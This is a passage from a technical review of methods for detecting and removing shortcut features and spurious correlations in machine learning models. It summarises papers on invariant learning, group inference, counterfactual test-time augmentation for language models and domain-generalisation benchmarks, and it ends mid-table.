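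Wang and Veitch then reversed the causal arrow, so that shape determined the label, and kept all the rates the same. Now ordinary IRMv1 found the shape predictor, and the weighted version gave the same output for every input. Balancing the classes before applying IRM amounts to assuming a different causal graph, though practitioners often do it as if it were a technical detail.

### If the assumed graph is wrong

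A wrong graph can therefore lead to a penalty that removes the intended feature or increases reliance on the shortcut. It may be impossible to detect the mistake from the data. When the labels in the two-bit problem are equally common in every domain, a graph with an arrow from shape to label and one with the arrow reversed both fit the data perfectly. A team has to know how its labels arose, for instance whether a radiologist assigned them by looking at the X-ray or they came from a laboratory test that didn't use it.

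The causal direction between input and label matters less when the correlation comes from selection. In Veitch and colleagues' theorem, the conditional independence condition then holds in both directions, as long as the correlation is purely spurious. Makar and colleagues created the correlation in their X-ray data by leaving out healthy women, so their penalty would be reasonable even if the image had determined the label. The risk of choosing the wrong condition is greatest when a common cause produces the correlation and it is unclear whether the input affects the label or the label affects the input.

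The graph can also have the right arrows but omit a common cause. Veitch and colleagues assume that V and X* have no common cause of their own. Suppose the men with pneumonia in a dataset tend to have more advanced disease than the women. Signs of severity would then differ between the sexes even among patients with pneumonia, and a conditional penalty would discourage the network from using those signs.

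Data augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of its inputs, can remove the need to choose between conditions. Wang and Veitch prove that it yields the best counterfactually invariant predictor under any of the three graphs if the alterations change only V, cover all its possible values, and leave the network's features unchanged. Brightening a retinal photograph probably meets the first requirement, but changing the colours in a bird photograph may make the bird look like a different species.

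## Can shortcuts be removed without labels for them or without retraining?

The method of Makar and colleagues handles only one binary shortcut, which someone must have identified and labelled in advance, and it works only on a model that the team can train. Other researchers have relaxed each of these requirements, usually by making a new assumption.

### Choosing among many candidates

Hospitals record many facts about each patient, and people may not know which of them a network could use as a shortcut. *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal* (Zheng and Makar, 2022) uses the example of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs of the retina. The recorded facts, called auxiliary labels, might include the type of camera and the patient's age, sex and medical history.

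Zheng and Makar show that it is enough to make the diagnosis independent of those labels that affect the image directly. The best predictor then uses X* alone, as in the original method. Camera quality and the patient's sex affect the image directly, so a network can infer them from it. High sugar intake can cause diabetes and so retinopathy, but it probably does not change the retina in any other way, so this label can be left out.

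Treating every label as a shortcut, just to be safe, would make the overlap condition much harder to meet. Twelve binary auxiliary labels and a binary diagnosis have 8,192 possible combinations, while two auxiliary labels and a diagnosis have eight. To find the labels that matter, Zheng and Makar apply two tests to each auxiliary label Vⁱ:

1. Discard Vⁱ if it is independent of Y given all the other auxiliary labels.
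2. Keep Vⁱ if the image X still depends on it given Y and all the other auxiliary labels.

Sugar intake passes the first test because it helps predict the disease. The second test excludes it because, once the diagnosis is known, the image contains no further information about diet.

Independence tests lose power when a variable has as many dimensions as an image. Zheng and Makar therefore train a network on half the data to predict the auxiliary labels from the image, then run the second test on the other half with the network's predictions in place of the image. They prove that this substitution is valid if some network of the chosen type could predict the relevant labels perfectly. For binary labels, it is also valid if such a network could achieve an error rate below the share of the smallest group. Under either condition, the selected set converges to the right one as the data grows.

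This guarantee does not cover any particular sample. Zheng and Makar treat two variables as dependent only if the p-value is below 0.001, and both tests drop a label when the evidence of dependence is too weak. This strict threshold makes the tests less likely to keep a redundant label but more likely to miss a real shortcut, which is the more harmful error.

The second step adapts the weights and the penalty to labels of any type. The original weights come from a table of label and shortcut values, which is impossible to fill in for a continuous shortcut. Zheng and Makar instead shuffle the diagnoses among the patients, which breaks every link with the auxiliary labels, and train a classifier to tell shuffled pairs (y, v) from original ones. The weight is

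u(y, v) = P(shuffled | y, v) / P(original | y, v)

In the bird example, waterbirds on land make up 5% of the original pairs and 25% of the shuffled ones. A perfect classifier would give such a pair a 25/30 probability of being shuffled, so its weight is 25/5 = 5, as before. The penalty uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) instead of MMD. HSIC measures dependence between two variables of any type and dimension.

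The researchers tested the method on bird photographs with two shortcuts, the background and small black patches that imitate camera faults. The background agreed with the label in about 75% of training images, and the patches in about 65%. Ten other auxiliary labels affected the type of bird but not the image. The procedure picked both shortcuts and no other labels in all ten simulations. When the second test used the raw image, the procedure found both shortcuts in one simulation and only one of them in the other nine. When both correlations were reversed, the full method had the highest AUROC, ahead of a version that applied the weights and penalty to all twelve labels.

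The evidence from retinal photographs is weaker. Black patches were the only shortcut, so the method did not have to choose between shortcuts. When the correlation was reversed, the full method had an AUROC of 0.72 (standard error 0.026) and standard training had 0.69, so the difference could be due to chance. Both experiments used binary shortcuts, so the extension to continuous ones is untested.

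### Labels that are numbers

Group balancing needs a finite list of combinations of label and shortcut, which a continuous label such as a person's age does not provide. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut to Nowhere*, compared discrete and continuous labels using handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. When the label was the digit's identity, the network was almost always wrong if the colour was misleading. When the label was the digit's angle, the error grew gradually as the angle moved further from those usually paired with that colour. Training on examples with one label value therefore also helps the network with nearby values.

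Xu and colleagues use this in weighting the training examples. An example with label y, in the range of labels b, and with shortcut value a gets the weight

w = 1 / [p̂ₐ(y) · ñ(b, a)]^α

where p̂ₐ(y) is a smoothed estimate of how common the label is among examples with that shortcut value, ñ(b, a) is a count that borrows from similar shortcut values, and α sets the strength of the weighting. Suppose the task is to predict temperature from webcam images and the shortcut is the camera. If one camera has 10 images at around 25 degrees and a similar camera has 40, a 70:30 mix gives the first camera a count of 19, and its images get less extra weight than a count of 10 would give them. One version of the method treats cameras as similar if their temperatures have similar distributions, and another if the network's average features for them are similar.

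The table gives average absolute errors, so lower is better.

| Label | Shortcut | Standard training | Better of the two versions | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, from a face | Ethnic group | 7.39 | 7.22 | 7.23 |
| Temperature, from a webcam | Camera | 3.68 | 3.54 | 3.49 |
| Poverty index, from a satellite | Country | 0.504 | 0.486 | 0.492 |
| Run time of a program (ms) | Programming language | 268.7 | 243.4 | 248.2 |

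The gains over simpler kinds of weighting are small, but they are larger where data are scarce. For combinations of language and run time with fewer than 20 training examples, the error fell from 530 to as low as 414 milliseconds. For the most common combinations of age and ethnic group, standard training remained better. The shortcuts in all four datasets are categories, and the method needs a shortcut label on every training example.

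### Inferring the groups from a first model's mistakes

If a network relies on a shortcut, its mistakes fall mostly on the examples where the shortcut fails. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use these mistakes in place of group labels:

1. Train a network by ERM, but stop early, before it fits every example.
2. Collect the training examples it misclassifies.
3. Train a second network on data in which those examples appear many times.

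On Waterbirds, the first network misclassified 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. Such images made up 19% of its mistakes but only about 1% of the training set. The table gives worst-group accuracies.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Group DRO, with group labels in training | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| Just Train Twice, settings chosen by average accuracy | 62.5% | 40.6% |

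Liu and colleagues chose the settings for the first three rows by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. Without those labels, the method did worse than the ERM in the first row. It therefore still depends on knowing the shortcut, although it needs far fewer labels. On Waterbirds, it reached 86.9% with about 120 labelled validation images, but only 76.0% with half as many.

In *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020) instead infer domains for IRM or group DRO. They keep the first model fixed, give each example a probability of belonging to each of two domains, and adjust these probabilities to maximise the IRM penalty on that model. If the model uses only colour in Colored MNIST, the penalty is largest when one domain contains all the digits whose colour matches the label and the other contains the rest. Shape, unlike colour,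 then predicts the label equally well in both domains, with 75% accuracy.

This split makes the instability of colour more obvious than the original domains do. IRM reached 68.4% test accuracy with the inferred domains and 65.5% with the original ones. On Waterbirds, group DRO with inferred domains raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%.

The method depends on the first model having learned the shortcut. Creager and colleagues showed this by varying the share of labels flipped at random, normally 25%. With less than 10% flipped, shape predicts the label better than colour, so the first model learns shape. The inferred domains then make shape look unreliable, and the final model did badly on a task that ERM alone handled well.

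### Two processes behind the same data

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that no algorithm can avoid this failure if it has only inputs and labels. Their example uses one bit each for shape, colour and the label, and describes two processes that could have generated the data. In the first, which is the Colored MNIST process, colour is spurious. In the second, colour determines the label apart from noise, and shape is spurious. The table shows how often each feature agrees with the label.

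| Data | First process: shape | First process: colour | Second process: shape | Second process: colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First domain | 75% | 80% | 80% | 85% |
| Second domain | 75% | 90% | 70% | 85% |
| Both domains pooled | 75% | 85% | 75% | 85% |

The pooled data are identical for the two processes. Shape and colour both agree with the label in 63.75% of examples, only shape agrees in 11.25%, only colour in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. Someone who knows which domain each example came from can see that colour varies in the first process and shape in the second. Without that knowledge, no algorithm can tell the processes apart, for the same reason as when colour agreed with the label in 85% of images in both domains.

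Lin and colleagues built image datasets for both processes and tested them in a new domain where the spurious feature matched the label in only 10% of cases.

| Method | Colour is spurious | Shape is spurious |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Environment inference | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM with the true domains | 66.4% | 84.7% |

A general theorem shows that any distribution with spurious features could also have come from a process with different stable features. Methods such as environment inference can still work, but only because they add an assumption, usually that the first model relies on the shortcut. This assumption often holds on benchmarks designed to make ERM fail, but a team with a new dataset cannot check it from the inputs and labels alone.

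Extra information about each example can replace the assumption. Lin and colleagues propose using a variable Z, such as the time or place of a photograph, to divide the data into domains. Their method, ZIN, searches for the division by Z that gives the largest invariance penalty, while training a predictor to keep that penalty small. They prove that ZIN finds the stable features under two main conditions, both necessary. The stable features must predict the label equally well however Z divides the data, and for every spurious feature, some division by Z must change its relation to the label. Environment inference violates the first condition because it can assign each example to a domain by its label.

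One experiment tested ZIN on celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise smiling and the shortcut was gender. The training data had no gender labels, but ZIN could use other annotations, such as "young" and "eyeglasses". In the worst test domain, ERM's accuracy was 47.6%. ZIN had the same accuracy with one annotation, but reached 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. IRM with domains based on gender reached 75.0%. One of the seven annotations was "high cheekbones", which smiling probably makes more prominent, so the experiment may not have met the first condition. A team also needs causal knowledge to choose Z, much as it does to choose an independence condition.

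Even a first model that relies entirely on shortcuts may not reveal all of them. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, analyse data with two independent shortcuts of different strengths. Suppose colour agrees with the label in 90% of images and a patch in the corner agrees in 80%. A model that uses both follows colour whenever they disagree, so it is wrong only when colour disagrees with the label. Grouping images by whether the model classifies them correctly therefore separates them by whether colour agrees with the label. The patch still agrees with the label in 80% of images in both groups, so an invariance objective treats it as a stable feature.

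Chen and colleagues derive two conditions that inferred groups must meet. Any combination of spurious features that carries information about the label must predict it better in some groups than in others, and every group must have the same mix of labels. Their method divides examples by the first model's output until that output no longer predicts the label within a group, then reweights the examples so that every group has the same mix of labels. They prove that this removes all the spurious features if the first model is the best possible predictor based on those features alone.

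In their test with colour and a patch as shortcuts, ERM and environment inference with IRM both scored 50.6% when the researchers chose settings using data like the training set. Their own method scored 62.5%, and the best possible accuracy without the shortcuts was about 75%. The improvement shows that the division into groups matters, but the proof requires a first model that uses no intended features, and nobody can confirm that without knowing what the shortcuts are.

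### Averaging over rewritten inputs

All these methods train a model, which people who use a large language model often cannot do. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, correct the predictions of a finished model instead. An editor, which can be a second language model, rewrites the input once for each value of the shortcut. If the task is to recognise someone's occupation from a biography and gender is the shortcut, the editor produces one version about a man and one about a woman. The corrected prediction is a weighted average of the model's predictions for these versions:

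f(x) = Σₛ wₛ(x) · M(τ(x, s))

where τ(x, s) is text x rewritten with shortcut value s, M is the probability that the model gives to label 1, and the weights wₛ add up to 1.

With a perfect editor, two biographies that differ only in gender lead to the same pair of rewritten texts. If the weights also don't depend on the original gender, both biographies get the same prediction. This is counterfactual invariance exactly as Veitch and colleagues define it, and it holds for every individual text. The method needs no shortcut labels, because the editor overwrites whatever gender the text had.

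Matton and colleagues assume the same anti-causal graph and the same kind of shift as Makar and colleagues. They also assume that the model's predictions match the true probabilities in its training data. Writing X_Y for the part of the text that reflects the label, they prove that the best weights are

wₛ*(x) = P_train(S = s | X_Y)

By the law of total probability, averaging P(Y = 1 | X_Y, S = s) over the shortcut values, weighted by their training probabilities P(S = s | X_Y), gives P(Y = 1 | X_Y). This is the best prediction that can be made without the shortcut.

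### Why equal weights keep the ranking

The best weights depend on the training data, which users rarely have. Equal weights are simpler, and their effect follows from the same addition of log-odds as in the bird example:

logit M(τ(x, s)) = logit f*(x) + λ(s), with λ(s) = log [P_train(s | Y=1) / P_train(s | Y=0)]

Here f* is the best prediction that ignores the shortcut, and logit p is the log-odds, log [p / (1 − p)]. Changing the shortcut shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every text.

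Suppose the label is 1 for paralegals and 0 for attorneys, and that in the training data 95% of paralegals are women and 95% of attorneys are men. Then λ is log 19, about 2.9, for women and about −2.9 for men. The table shows the predicted probability of "paralegal" for three biographies.

| Best prediction from content alone | Version about a woman | Version about a man | Average with equal weights | Best weight on the woman's version |
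|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 97% | 7% | 52% | 59% |
| 80% | 99% | 17% | 58% | 77% |
| 95% | 99.7% | 50% | 75% | 90.5% |

Equal weights put the three biographies in the right order, because stronger evidence from the content raises the prediction for both versions. Any weights fixed in advance do the same, so in theory they give the same AUROC as the best weights. But the probabilities are wrong. An 80% chance comes out as 58%, which matters to anyone who acts on the number or applies a threshold to it.

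A neutral version of the text would avoid this problem if it were equally common under both labels, since λ would then be zero, but such a version can be hard to find. In one of the paper's experiments, a language model grades mathematical solutions, and the shortcut is a sentence giving the user's opinion. In training, the sentence "I'm unsure whether this solution is correct" accompanied 47.5% of the correct solutions and 2.5% of the incorrect ones, so despite its neutral wording, it was strong evidence of correctness for a model trained on these data.

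### Estimating the weights, and three checks

Language models also assign a probability to any text, and Matton and colleagues use this to estimate the best weights. They weight each version in proportion to the probability the model assigns to its text. If a biography describes typical paralegal work, a model trained on the data above should assign a higher probability to the version about a woman. The estimate is correct if the model's text probabilities match the training data and the versions differ in probability only because of the shortcut. The second condition fails if a rewrite is clumsy or longer than the original.

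Three checks, which need only a batch of unlabelled texts, determine whether to use the estimated weights:

1. **Strength.** Changing the shortcut must shift the log-odds by at least 0.5 on average. If the shift is smaller, equal weights are already close to the best ones. In the example above it is 5.9.
2. **Collapse.** The median weight on any one shortcut value must not exceed 0.8. A higher median suggests that the editor or the model systematically favours one version.
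3. **Alignment.** The weight on the version that favours label 1 should rise with the evidence for label 1 in the content, as it does in the last column of the table. The rank correlation between the two must be at least 0.5.

If any check fails, the method uses equal weights. Matton and colleagues fixed the thresholds before running the checks. They chose cautious thresholds because using equal weights unnecessarily worsens only calibration, while using wrong weights can also worsen the ranking.

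### Results for six language models

The researchers tested six open models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 families. One task was to grade 2,600 mathematical solutions, with the user's opinion as the shortcut. The other was to tell attorneys from paralegals in 582 biographies, with gender as the shortcut. The researchers fine-tuned each model on data in which the shortcut matched the correct answer 95% of the time, then tested it with the correlation reversed. They trained each model in two ways, either to predict both the text and the answer or to predict only the answer. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the six models.

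| Method | Maths, text and answer | Biographies, text and answer | Maths, answer only | Biographies, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.062 | 0.271 | 0.077 | 0.378 |
| Equal weights | 0.700 | 0.913 | 0.676 | 0.945 |
| Estimated weights | 0.745 | 0.930 | 0.654 | 0.814 |
| Weights chosen by the checks | 0.725 | 0.930 | 0.676 | 0.945 |
| Fine-tuning on balanced data | 0.688 | 0.938 | 0.791 | 0.945 |

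Estimated weights worked well for models that had learned to predict the text. They worked badly for models that had learned only the answer, because nothing in their training made their text probabilities reflect the correlation. In most cases, the checks could distinguish between these situations without information about how the models had been trained. Estimated weights also improved calibration where, in theory, they should. On biographies, for models trained on both text and answer, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies was 0.05 with estimated weights and 0.18 with equal weights.

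On maths with answer-only training, the corrected models scored well below those trained on balanced data (0.676 versus 0.791). With a weaker 75% shortcut, the gap disappeared. The gap probably arose because models with a very strong shortcut available learned less about judging the solutions, and averaging cannot add what a model has not learned. Models without any fine-tuning show a similar limit. The correction raised their AUROC on the maths task from 0.113 to 0.609, so it removed most of the harm from the user's misleading opinion, but their accuracy was still only 56.5%.

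The correction lowers performance when the shortcut remains reliable. On test data with the same correlation as in training, the uncorrected models trained on text and answer scored 0.961 on maths and 0.988 on biographies, while the corrected ones scored 0.725 and 0.921.

Both tasks were also easy for the editor. In maths, a simple rule replaced one sentence. Claude Opus edited the biographies, and the researchers had already used it to create the reversed correlation. At least 228 of the 291 paralegal biographies in that test were already rewrites, because only 48 of the originals were about men. The test also included only paralegal biographies that the editor could turn into male, female and neutral versions. Results might be worse for texts in which gender is harder to change, such as an account of a career in a women's sports league.

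Someone must still name the shortcut and list its values before the editor can change them. Matton and colleagues suggest combining their method with shortcut discovery, but Lin and colleagues proved that shortcuts can't be discovered from inputs and labels alone without further assumptions.

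## Do these methods beat standard training on data from new domains?

Standard training has been hard to beat on data from real new domains, such as another hospital, camera or country. These domains differ from the training data in many ways at once, and the differences aren't chosen to suit a method. In most of the experiments described so far, by contrast, researchers planted or strengthened the shortcut. Researchers disagree about whether standard training is hard to beat because it works well or because the tests are poor.

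### DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced the benchmark suite DomainBed because earlier papers had used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings, which made their results hard to compare. Two of its seven image datasets, Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST, consist of altered digits. In Rotated MNIST, the domains are angles of rotation. The other five datasets consist of ordinary pictures. In PACS, for example, the domains are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and in Terra Incognita they are four places where automatic cameras photographed wild animals.

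The researchers compared ERM with eight other algorithms, including IRM, group DRO with domains as the groups, and several that match feature distributions. For every algorithm and held-out domain, they tried 20 random combinations of settings. They repeated the whole study three times, which meant training 45,900 networks.

One of the 20 networks has to become the final model, and it is not obvious how to choose it without data from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried three ways:

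1. **Training-domain validation.** Choose the network that does best on held-out images from the training domains. This assumes that the test domain resembles them.
2. **Leave one domain out.** Leave out each training domain in turn, train on the rest, and choose the settings that do best on the omitted domains. This assumes that all the domains, including the test domain, come from one population.
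3. **Test-domain validation.** Choose the network that does best on images from the test domain. Nobody could do this in practice, but it shows how much a better selection method might gain.

The table gives average accuracies over the seven datasets.

| Algorithm | Training-domain validation | Leave one domain out | Test-domain validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
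| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |

No algorithm beat ERM by more than one point in average accuracy with any of the model selection methods. ERM also beat the best earlier results on four of the datasets. On PACS, for instance, it scored 85.7%, compared with 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network (ResNet-50), random changes to the training images and careful tuning. They add that other algorithms might gain from the same improvements.

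Model selection can cancel the benefit of the training objective. This happened to IRM in the earlier results on Colored MNIST, where validation on images from the training domains favoured settings that let the network use colour. Holding out one training domain for validation does not help either, because there are only two, which leaves IRM a single domain to train on and nothing to compare it with. Averaged over the three choices of test domain, IRM scored 51.8% on Colored MNIST with training-domain validation and 70.2% with test-domain validation, while ERM scored 52.0% and 58.5%. IRM's small lead over ERM in the last column of the table comes entirely from this dataset. On the other six, ERM was ahead by 1.8 points on average.

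Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that anyone who proposes an algorithm should also specify how to choose its settings, but their results did not settle which selection method is right. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, point out that accuracy in the training domains can trade off against accuracy in new ones. When it does, training-domain validation selects the wrong models, and the trade-off will not show up in a benchmark where this method is recommended.

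DomainBed's scores are now mainly of historical interest, and later work also recommends changing the protocol. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) recommends testing on several domains instead of one, and starting from networks that are untrained or were pretrained without labels.

### Sorting features by cause and effect

Image benchmarks cannot easily show whether causal features generalise better, because nobody can list the features a network uses. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, used tables instead, where every column is a named feature. Their 16 tasks include predicting income, unemployment, diabetes, voting and death in hospital. They consulted published research and a medical practitioner to sort the features into overlapping sets.

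| Set | Criterion | Examples for diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Almost certainly affects the outcome, and the reverse is hard to argue | Sex, education, having been a smoker |
| Arguably causal | All the causal features, plus plausible causes and features that may be both cause and effect | Obesity, diet |
| Anti-causal | Almost certainly an effect of the outcome | High blood pressure, heart disease |

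The causal sets contained only 4 of 25 features for diabetes, 8 of 54 for voting, and 5 of 7,491 for death in hospital. For each set, Nastl and Hardt trained many kinds of model, from decision tree ensembles to neural networks, and tuned each on data from the training domains.

Models that used all the features were the most accurate in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error, in both the training domains and the new one. Models that used the arguably causal features came next, and those that used only the causal features came last. Causal features did not make accuracy more stable either. In seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly less in the new domain for models with all the features than for models with only the causal ones. It fell less for the causal models in just one task, predicting death in hospital, where they simply predicted the most common outcome. In seven tasks, the causal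 models did little more than predict the most common outcome.

In all five tasks with features that are effects of the outcome, adding even these to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain. Used alone, the effects did no better than a constant prediction in the training domains.

In the eight tasks with enough training domains to use IRM, REx, the AND-mask and two related methods, none of the five methods beat a standard model trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction returned any causes in only one of six tasks.

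Nastl and Hardt stress that their results do not contradict the theory. The theory guarantees that a predictor based on all the direct causes has the lowest worst-case error when the other variables may change by any amount. Under a moderate change, another predictor may have lower error. The theory also assumes that the data include every direct cause.

They also suggest why ERM does well. They argue that if the domains differ only in how often each kind of example occurs, the best classifier in one domain is the best in all of them. This is true if the frequencies change only with the features, but not if they also change with the label, as they do in Colored MNIST. There, every combination of shape, colour and label occurs in every domain, but the best classifier changes.

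### Which features had shifted?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that the features in these datasets did not behave as the theory requires. They examined the three tasks where causal models had fallen furthest behind: income, public health insurance and voting. Nastl and Hardt had measured concept shift, the change in each feature's relation to the outcome between domains. Some of the largest shifts were in features they had classified as causal, such as place of birth and race in the income data, and age and two kinds of disability in the insurance data. Many non-causal features had barely shifted, so a model that used them gained accuracy with little risk.

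Machlanski and colleagues take this as a sign that Nastl and Hardt misclassified some features or that unmeasured variables affected both the features and the outcome. They illustrate the effect of a shift with simulated data:

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise

Here x is the causal feature, r is a set of other features with coefficients b, and s is 1 in training. A regression on all the features did better than one on x alone when s was also 1 in the test data, but worse when s was −1.

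To calculate how large the shift has to be, suppose the features are independent with variance 1, the noise has variance 1, and the squared coefficients in b add up to 1.

| Value of s in the new domain | Squared error, x only | Squared error, all features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| −1 | 2 | 5 |

The full model therefore performs better until the unstable relation has lost half its strength. However, the simulation illustrates stability better than causality. The equation computes y from r, so the features in r are, strictly speaking, causes of y whose effect changes.

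Nastl and Hardt's result suggests that, on tables like these, keeping only the features known to be causal lowers accuracy without making it more stable. It does not show that a complete set of direct causes would fail, because none of the tasks is known to include one. Machlanski and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for three of the 16 tasks, but they did not retrain the models on the features that stayed stable. Their diagnosis also requires labelled data from the new domain, so a team could not use it beforehand to choose features.

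The two papers disagree less than they may seem to. Nastl and Hardt note that social scientists rarely expect causal effects to be the same everywhere. For instance, smaller classes improved learning much more in Tennessee than in California. A causal feature's relationship to the outcome can therefore change between domains.

### Benchmarks without a harmful shift

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, make a similar argument about benchmarks in general. If models rely on spurious correlations, those with the highest accuracy in the training domains should often do worse in new ones. On most benchmarks they do better. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reported this pattern for variants of two standard image collections, satellite images and wildlife photographs, among others. In formal terms, there is a number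 a and a small ε such that, for every model,

|Φ⁻¹(accuracy in training domains) − a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy in new domain)| ≤ ε

where Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, stretches differences near 0% and 100%. If a is positive, the two accuracies rise together.

Some researchers take this as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare. Salaudeen and colleagues argue instead that the test domains contain no shift that would expose them. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), an earlier workshop paper by three of the same researchers, describes such a shift as one that reverses the spurious correlation or makes its signal weak enough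 relative to the noise.

A small example shows why a slight weakening is not enough. The label y is +1 or −1. In training, a stable feature and a spurious feature each have mean y and independent noise of variance 1, so the best classifier adds them. In the new domain, the spurious feature has mean θy.

| θ | Accuracy with both features | Accuracy with the stable feature only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 92% | 84% |
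| 0.5 | 86% | 84% |
| 0 | 76% | 84% |
| −1 (full reversal) | 50% | 84% |

The spurious feature does harm only when θ is below about 0.41. If θ stays at 1 and the feature becomes noisier instead, it does harm only when its noise variance more than triples.

The example also explains the link to accuracy on the line. Suppose the models give the stable feature a weight of 1 and differ only in the weight k, between 0 and 1, that they give the spurious one. Training accuracy rises steadily with k. Accuracy in the new domain is Φ((1 + θk)/√(1 + k²)), which rises until k reaches θ and then falls. The two accuracies therefore rise together when θ is 1, but when θ is zero or negative, accuracy in the new domain falls as training accuracy rises.

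Real models also differ in how well they recognise the stable features, and better recognition raises accuracy on both the training domains and new ones. Accuracy on the line is therefore good evidence that ignoring shortcuts does not improve scores on a benchmark as a whole, but weaker evidence that no shortcut did harm.

Salaudeen and colleagues audited the leading datasets and found that most still showed accuracy on the line, meaning that models with higher accuracy on the training domains also tended to have higher accuracy on the new ones. Only a few datasets met the conditions. Colored MNIST meets them by design when the test domain is the one where the link between colour and label is reversed. For future benchmarks, the researchers recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change the correlations. In *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*,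 an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Salaudeen objects to the assumption that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in use.

### Failures hidden in the average

A dataset that shows accuracy on the line overall can still contain many examples for which the pattern reverses. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to find them:

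1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the training domains.
2. Record which models classify each test example correctly.
3. Search for a subset of a chosen size on which accuracy has the most negative correlation with accuracy in the training domains.
4. Check the correlation with models that played no part in the search.

The table shows the largest subsets with a correlation below −0.3.

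| Dataset | Test examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments (CivilComments) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue slides (Camelyon), one unseen hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS, photographs of objects | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tissue slides (Camelyon), another unseen hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
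| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The X-ray models were trained on four collections and tested on detecting any abnormality in images from a fifth. The correlation between the two accuracies was 0.86 over the whole fifth collection, but −0.60 on the subset. Terra Incognita and PACS also had strong positive correlations overall, at 0.89 and 0.81. All three therefore fail the test of Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues as complete benchmarks, although parts of them would pass.

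A search for a negative correlation might find one by chance, so the researchers compared its results with those from other ways of choosing examples. The correlation stayed strongly positive on random subsets and was near zero on the examples that models most often misclassified. The negative correlations weakened but did not disappear when the search and the check used different types of network.

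The correlation is based on average accuracy over the subset, so a minority of examples with a strong reversal can outweigh many with none. Better models may therefore do worse on only some of the X-rays in the 77%. Wrong labels could also contribute, because a better model would disagree with them more often, but this is a more plausible explanation for 250 pictures in PACS than for 55,000 X-rays. The check used new models but the same images, so it did not test whether the pattern would hold for other patients at the same hospital.

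The X-ray subset differed from the rest of the collection in patients' sex and race and in some conditions, including those affecting the lining of the lungs. Most datasets have no such records, however, and descriptions generated by AI models did not reliably explain what the selected images had in common. OODSelect can reveal a failure hidden by a benchmark average, but it usually cannot identify the shortcut that caused it.

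### Repairing a biased network with little data

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared methods for correcting a network that has already learned a shortcut. They used five image datasets:

- **Squares**: judge whether a small square is bright or dark, with background brightness as the shortcut.
- **Smiling**: recognise smiles in CelebA photographs, with the opacity of an added watermark as the shortcut.
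- **Blond**: recognise blond hair in CelebA photographs, with gender as the shortcut.
- **Camelyon17**: detect cancer in tissue slides from two hospitals, with each hospital's colour tint as the shortcut.
- **Follicles**: classify the maturity of ovarian follicles, with their size as the shortcut. This correlation occurred naturally.

The datasets were deliberately small. All except Follicles had 800 training images and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, the shortcut agreed with the label in 98% of images in both classes. In the asymmetric version, the shortcut was rare in one class and appeared in half the images of the other. Each rare combination of class and shortcut had eight training images and two validation images.

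Two of the methods, last-layer retraining and group DRO, appeared earlier. The others come from research on explaining what networks do. P-ClArC finds the direction in a network's features that corresponds to the shortcut and removes that direction. RR-ClArC penalises the network if its output changes along that direction. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) alters each image until the network changes its prediction, and a teacher then judges whether the true label has changed. If it has not, CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with its original label.

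The table gives the average of the four group accuracies when the researchers supplied true group labels, which CFKD does not use.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 94.5% | 79.6% | 78.6% | 61.3% | 52.1% |
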